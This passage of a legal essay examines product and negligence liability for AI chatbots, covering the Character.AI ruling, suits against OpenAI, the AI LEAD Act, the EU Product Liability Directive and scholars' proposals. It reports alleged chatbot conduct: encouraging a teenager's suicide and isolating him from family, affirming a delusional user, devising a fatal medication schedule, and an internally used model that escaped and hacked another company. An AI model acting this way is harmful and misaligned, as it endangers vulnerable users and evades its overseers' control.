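The line between design and expression is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a social network. On Instagram, other people write the posts and the company designs the feed, so a court can at least separate the two. Character Technologies built the system that wrote the messages. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. The "Uhm" and a character's claim to be a real person are also design choices, but they reach the user as words. Conway did not have to decide where the line falls, because the complaint alleged enough about design for the claim to survive.

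Conway also left the free-speech question undecided. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, but had not explained why the similarity mattered. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves that choice to an AI system. A later court that hears a fuller argument could find that the output is protected, and many claims about what chatbots tell people would then be at risk of failing.

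The part of the ruling about Google may matter most to companies that supply models to others. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product and the combination caused the defect. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google later supplied the computing power the app needed to run. Conway said that using technology similar to what Google had already made public would not have been enough to keep Google in the case, but the closer involvement Garcia alleged was. A model developer may now be in a similar position to Buick's wheel supplier, whose duty Cardozo left undecided.

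Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and nobody had proved that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. The judge refused the defendants permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025 (National Law Review), and the parties settled in January 2026, so there was no verdict and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending design-based analysis to AI systems, but one trial judge's preliminary ruling is limited evidence of that. The law professor Eric Goldman was more careful, warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this sort might give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, so claimants who have not settled must compete with its other creditors for its assets,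 unless they can recover from a richer defendant such as Google.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the litigation now concerns ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued its developer, OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Other families also sued, and in 2026 a judge grouped the California cases in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That title is an administrative label and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among the first eight, two of them over the deaths of minors. By 1 December 2026 the group included 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese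 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

OpenAI responded to the Raines' claims by arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm. The company added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Breaking the terms is unlikely to be a complete defence in California, where a design must be safe for any reasonably foreseeable use, because it is highly foreseeable that teenagers will ignore terms of service. These messages directing Adam to seek help could support either side, since they suggest that the safeguards worked but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

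OpenAI has a different defence when the victim is a third party. A woman is suing in Florida over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Foreseeability is a serious obstacle for such plaintiffs. Ameer overcame it at the same early stage by alleging that Lyft knew of earlier carjackings carried out the same way.

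Some of the newer suits look much more like the mushroom case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. The parents say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The alleged cause of death is the advice itself. If Conway's distinction applies, the parents will need to identify a design defect, such as the lack of a safeguard that would have sent their daughter to a doctor.

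No court had decided whether ChatGPT is a product when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. A federal judge had let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the dispute was about whether a similar case in state court should take priority. The San Francisco court will be able to consider the 2023 state social media ruling. That ruling does not bind other judges, but its point about tailoring applies more strongly to ChatGPT, which writes a new reply to every user.

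On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled with states in August. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for younger users. A state does not have to show that ChatGPT is a product to win a claim that a company misled the public.

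### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would make AI systems products under federal law. Injured people and attorneys general could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could keep stronger rules. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

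### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since a directive of 1985, which left the status of software unclear. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces it and includes software in its definition of a product, a point that an American plaintiff may spend a year arguing over. The recitals, which explain the articles, include AI systems and cover software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud.

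The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has someone else develop it and sells it under its own name. A company that supplies a defective component, such as an AI model, is liable alongside the company that built it into a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is also liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

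Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the Directive lists circumstances that a court must consider, including reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A developer that designs a system capable of unexpected behaviour therefore remains responsible for the harm that behaviour causes.

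Manufacturers of ordinary goods can defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive largely removes that defence for software that the manufacturer still controls. A developer that can update its chatbot is liable for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep it safe. Section 402A, by contrast, was written for goods that the seller no longer controls after the sale, such as a bottle or a lathe.

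Under the Directive, people can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a person rejected by a biased hiring system must rely on other laws.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

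- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Presumed defect.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
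- **Presumed causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. These rules answer Traynor's complaint about secret manufacturing processes.

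Developers keep an important defence, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under their control. The test is what anyone could have known, regardless of what the developer knew. If a company keeps updating a chatbot, the period of control runs well past the launch. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial.

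Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products, although a substantial update can turn an old system into a new product. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Judges must read that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

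In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

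### One injury under both systems

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. She has already used one cleaning product, and the chatbot tells her to pour in another. The mixture gives off a gas that damages her lungs. The developer released this version in 2027, and its terms warn that answers may be wrong.

In California, Marta must first persuade a judge that the chatbot is a product. If she complains only that the answer was wrong, she is in the same position as the people who trusted the mushroom guide. Her lawyer will instead allege that she was injured because the developer left out a safeguard against dangerous chemical combinations. If the judge agrees and the risk-utility test applies, the burden shifts to the developer to prove that its design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer might show that a stricter filter would also block thousands of harmless questions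 about cleaning. It may also raise a First Amendment defense. If the judge decides that the chatbot is not a product, Marta has to prove negligence, perhaps with test results showing that the company knew about such answers. She can usually obtain those results only if her case reaches the exchange of evidence.

If Spain has adopted the Directive into national law by then, the chatbot is a product there and the disclaimer does not protect the developer. Marta proves her injury and produces the conversation, which should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure of the safety tests. If the developer withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If the developer hands over material that no outsider could interpret, she may need to show only that a defect is likely. The developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, but that is hard to argue when the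 hazard is a familiar household one.

Marta still faces a version of the mushroom problem, because the Directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Marta would answer that she is suing over the software that generated the advice, and a program that produces dangerous instructions on request is easier to call defective than a newspaper. Until the Court of Justice rules on a chatbot, her Spanish lawyer would be wise to plead the missing safeguard as well.

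## Whether the model suits AI developers

American judges have mostly decided whether software is a product by asking how closely it resembles a physical thing. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that they should instead ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software. The 1998 Restatement allows this approach in doubtful cases, and some courts already use it. A federal court in Hawaii held that a scuba-diving class was not a product because the operator sold it to a small group of customers rather than the general public. A federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products because every buyer received the same mass-produced chart.

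ChatGPT is a product by that test. Its replies differ from user to user, but everyone uses the same system, so a single flaw can appear in millions of conversations. An AI agent that a developer trains on one law firm's files would look more like a service.

Sharkey also favours placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Between a developer and an ordinary user, this is usually the developer, because it can correct a fault once for everybody. It is less obvious who that party is when someone else has altered the model. Sharkey relies on a Supreme Court case about a turbine that was harmless until another company added asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine's manufacturer could still have a duty to warn of the asbestos. She infers that the developer of an image generator may have to add safeguards once it learns that people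 are retraining it to make sexual images of children.

However, that was a maritime case, and California's highest court had refused to hold a manufacturer liable for other companies' parts in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the dangers of every product that someone might combine with theirs. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks this worry applies even more strongly to general-purpose AI models, because people can adapt them to almost anything.

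Sharkey also argues that lawsuits bring out information about risks. Regulators review a drug's trials before it goes on sale, but some side effects appear only when many more people take it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. She would use products liability the same way for AI while regulators learn enough to write good rules, and would eventually have both liability and regulation.

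### Traynor's reasons applied to a chatbot

Traynor's argument about prevention applies well to a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers. The developer can monitor how people use the chatbot and change it overnight, whereas a bottler loses control of a bottle on delivery. But the easiest way to prevent harm may be to make the chatbot refuse to answer, which makes it less useful. Bottlers rarely face this problem because they can strengthen a bottle without changing the drink. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, and earns almost nothing extra when the answer helps a worried parent, it will make the chatbot refuse too often.

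Spreading the loss across customers also works in ordinary cases. If a chatbot with 20 million subscribers injures 40 people a year, at an average cost of $1 million per person, full compensation adds $2 to each annual subscription. Loss spreading fails if the model is free to download, since there is no price to raise, or if the damages exceed the company's assets.

Traynor's argument about secrecy is the strongest of his reasons here. An injured user often has a record of the conversation, which is better evidence than Gladys Escola's broken bottle, but the developer holds the safety tests and internal warnings. Expert witnesses may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many leading outside testers used to work for the big AI companies, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to examine new models.

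Traynor could assume that a manufacturer understood its own process, while AI developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular reply. This difference matters less than it seems because courts can judge a developer by what it tested, what it knew and what it decided to release, just as they judge careless drivers without knowing what happened in their brains.

Traynor's remaining arguments apply less well to AI developers. Chatbot companies advertise, as he said manufacturers did, but they also tell people to check the answers. His argument that suing the manufacturer directly saves a lawsuit assumed that a retailer could pass its losses back to the manufacturer. In AI, contracts can shift losses in the opposite direction. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, includes a finding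 that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that buy access to their models. If that is right, letting victims sue the developer directly would change who finally pays, as well as saving a lawsuit.

### What counts as a defect

A trained model rarely has a manufacturing defect. Every copy contains the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so a harmful reply usually comes from a model that is working as built. The developer designs part of the model's behavior directly, by writing the standing instructions and choosing the filters, but an automated process of trial and error finds the weights, so nobody chose the particular numbers that lead a model to agree with a delusional user.

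A plaintiff who must show a reasonable alternative design can point to a missing filter or a better instruction, but cannot redesign the model itself as an engineer could redesign the lathe in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products. Some scholars would judge an AI system by its average performance rather than by a single failure. That test is sensible for self-driving cars, because a court can compare their crashes per mile, but there is no similar common measure for a chatbot that helps people with homework, medicines and loneliness.

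Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the 1998 Restatement penalizes developers who try to make their systems safer. Under the Restatement, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its manufacturer evidently intended. A manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate under specified physical conditions, so an airbag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But developers give AI safety measures goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm of the kind the measure was meant to prevent therefore departs from the developer's intention, and the developer is strictly liable for it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

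Suppose an unfiltered chatbot gives 10,000 dangerous replies a year, and one in a hundred injures someone, at a cost of $1 million each. A filter that stops 99% of those replies cuts the injuries from 100 to one. On Geistfeld's reading, the developer owes that one victim $1 million no matter how carefully it built the filter. A rival with no filter has not departed from an intention to block dangerous replies, so its victims must prove that its design was defective.

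That is unfair to the careful developer, but this filter is still worth installing. Leaving aside what it costs, it replaces a possible bill of $100 million with a certain bill of $1 million, which leaves the developer better off unless victims would win fewer than 1% of their design claims. The tax discourages weak filters more. A filter that stops only 20% of dangerous replies leaves 80 injuries and a certain bill of $80 million, so the company is better off without it unless victims would win more than 80% of their design claims. First attempts at controlling a new danger may well be that weak.

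Geistfeld proposes returning to Section 402A, which he and Green both read as a rule about products that perform more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned that the filter sometimes fails do not expect it to be perfect, so one dangerous reply does not prove a malfunction. A court might reach the same result under the 1998 Restatement by treating the filter's tested success rate as the performance the developer intended.

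Consumer expectations are also a poor guide when the victim never used the product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected victims' claim against a fertiliser manufacturer because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan fears that courts could reason similarly when a criminal uses an AI model to hurt someone who has never used it.

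### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, would rely mainly on negligence because it covers everything a developer does, while products liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution. If an employee steals a model and uses it to kill people, products liability does not apply because the developer did not distribute the model. It also does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and Ramakrishnan notes that one such model has already escaped and hacked another company. A company that gives a model away to promote its other business may count as a distributor, but someone who releases a model with no commercial motive almost certainly does not.

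Negligence law can cover all these cases. In 2008, for example, Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Courts could instead broaden the meaning of distribution, but because everyone who commercially distributes a defective product is liable for it, a hobbyist who built an app on a free model might then be liable along with the developer.

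He also worries about what jurors will focus on. California's standard instruction on design defects tells them to consider the cost and feasibility of a safer design, while the instruction on negligence asks what a reasonably careful person would have done. Suppose a developer's employees ignore an alert that someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. The model's design may be sound, and the complaint is that the employees didn't act on the alert.

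Plaintiffs in many states can bring both negligence and strict products liability claims, which reduces the problem. But the same jury hears both, and the judge may not let it find that a manufacturer designed a product negligently if it also finds that the product was not defective. According to Ramakrishnan, Sharkey answers that a developer's choices about data and testing can serve as evidence in a products claim. That works when poor testing left a flaw in the model, but less well when the failure came from the staff who were supposed to monitor it.

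The two scholars also disagree about how liability affects information about risk. Ramakrishnan argues that any form of tort liability gives companies a reason not to investigate their products, because what they find may help a plaintiff prove causation or win punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). A lawsuit can uncover existing documents, but the fear of one can also stop a company from writing them. Sharkey's example of medicines is weaker than it looks, because drug companies must run trials and report dangers whether or not anyone sues. California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but regulators demand much more of a new drug.

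Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would relieve victims of some of the burden of proof. A jury could find a developer negligent from a model's behaviour alone if that behaviour was clearly unacceptable. Examples are encouraging a user to commit suicide, or agreeing with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to kill him. Courts might ask whether the same conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, and judges could go further and require it to prove this.

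This is close to what the majority did in Gladys Escola's case, and Traynor's objection applies here too: such a rule is strict liability under another name. Ramakrishnan partly accepts this objection and is open to a narrow rule of strict products liability for such extreme behaviour, because the behaviour is strong evidence of negligence anyway and the rule would do little to discourage useful answers. But the rule would not cover a model that the developer had never distributed.

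### Liability without a defect

Others would go beyond Section 402A and hold developers strictly liable even without a defect. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. When a driver hits someone, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking whether they ran the usual tests but not whether they should have built the system at all. Those tests may be inadequate because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe.

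Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release something can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also notes that courts have generally refused to apply the dynamite rule to sellers, as opposed to users, of dangerous things such as guns. A legislature could change that, but it would then have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that finds weaknesses in software can be as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them.

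The Future of Life Institute has written such a rule for state legislatures. Its bill applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure it leaves in brackets for legislators to settle. They would be strictly liable, without proof of any defect, if their models caused one of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
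- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill counts deaths, injuries and property damage that accumulate over twelve months, so a hundred separate suicides could qualify, but a single death like Adam Raine's would not. A company that releases its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill exempts businesses that only use the model, though other laws still apply to them. It also would not cover a developer that reached the same abilities with less computing power.

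The bill also prevents developers from blaming the model, which cannot be a party to a lawsuit. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a mock-juror experiment from November 2026, suggests that jurors may then blame someone else. In two scenarios, 199 Americans recruited online divided fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI. One-third gave the AI some of the blame. When told that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked to divide the blame again, participants often moved the AI's share to the victim and the user.

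In a third round, some participants learned of a rule under which a small change in fault causes a jump in compensation, and a calculator converted their percentages into money. This rarely changed their findings. The experiment was small, but the shift in blame matters because many states reduce a victim's damages in proportion to the victim's own fault. A judge who tells jurors that the AI cannot be at fault should probably add that its developer can be.

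Strict liability has a deeper problem with catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. In the table, the company's expected cost under strict liability is the price of the precautions plus the risk of catastrophe multiplied by its $5 billion in assets. The cost to society uses the full $200 billion instead.

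| Precautions | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company chooses the basic precautions, although the comprehensive ones are far better for society. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would work better, since a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. His figures only partly support this. If a jury would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, the company adopts them, because they cost $50 million and it would otherwise face an expected $60 million. But under Learned Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive precautions, because the last $150 million spent on them prevents $800 million of expected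 harm. A company held to that standard would find it cheaper to take the basic precautions and risk bankruptcy.

Weil recognises this problem and proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have been a disaster, the developer would also pay for the disaster it risked. This works only if there are enough near misses. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could account for a harm 1,000 times larger than anyone can insure. With only ten, they would probably be too small to deter the worst risks. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not cover near misses or require developers to carry insurance, so it would do little to deter a company that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan concludes that the largest dangers require regulation before any harm occurs.

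### Did the liability revolution fail?

Dean Ball would be wary of applying strict products liability to AI developers. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), he calls the mid-twentieth-century expansion of liability one of the worst policy failures of modern American history. Its supporters expected companies to compete on safety while insurance absorbed the cost. In his account, the country instead got fewer vaccine manufacturers, towns that could not buy insurance, doctors who ordered unnecessary tests, and a legal system in which a few plaintiffs win fortunes and most get nothing. He hears the same argument from people who want AI companies to be liable, who say that markets will not make the technology safe, regulators cannot keep up, and the companies can afford to pay.

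The resemblance is real, and the history of vaccines shows that liability can drive useful products off the market. But several of Ball's examples have little to do with strict products liability. Doctors practise defensive medicine because patients can sue them for negligence, and much of the liability that frightened towns was also for negligence. Those examples therefore count against negligence, the rule Ball prefers. His broader claim of failure is also too strong, since the evidence on safety is mixed and moderate liability was associated with more research spending.

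Ball also wrote at first that manufacturers were strictly liable for design defects, but he corrected this a week later in Hyperdimensional, citing the change in the 1998 Restatement. The correction weakens his warning, because most claims against AI developers will concern design or failure to warn, and applying today's products liability to them would not bring back the law of the 1970s. His warning applies better to proposals that drop the requirement of a defect.

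Ball's alternatives include protection from lawsuits for companies that follow agreed safety standards, and contracts that AI systems negotiate for the businesses using them. The contract system would shield AI companies from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders, and legislators could set minimum terms. Even so, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would depend on an agreement between other people, much as Winterbottom did when the mail coach collapsed. Ball accepts that contracts would not be enough for catastrophes.

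### Different rules for different harms

Some scholars argue that AI does not need a single liability rule. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. They think the difficulty of seeing inside a model is exaggerated, because courts can often judge a defendant's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the system reached its decision. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, likewise sees no reason to treat an AI-enabled treadmill like an AI demolition robot. The drawback of this approach is uncertainty about which rule applies, particularly for a chatbot that both gives medical advice and writes software.

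Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), adds a reason for caution about strict liability even where negligence is hard to prove. Like Polinsky and Shavell, he stresses that many victims already have health insurance, so a developer's customers would pay for additional insurance through higher prices. They would be worse off unless the extra safety was worth more to them than the extra insurance costs. This is a good objection to using liability mainly to spread medical costs, but it is weaker for people without health insurance and for losses that health insurance does not cover, such as a dead parent's income.

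Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are now drafting the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* together. The Institute announced this set of principles for courts and legislators in 2024 and has not finished it. Geistfeld said at the time that there were too few cases to restate, although a shortage of cases had not kept Prosser from restating strict products liability in the 1960s. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It therefore excludes the severe distress of a child whom a chatbot has drawn into sexual conversation, one of the harms for which Ramakrishnan most wants a new duty of care.
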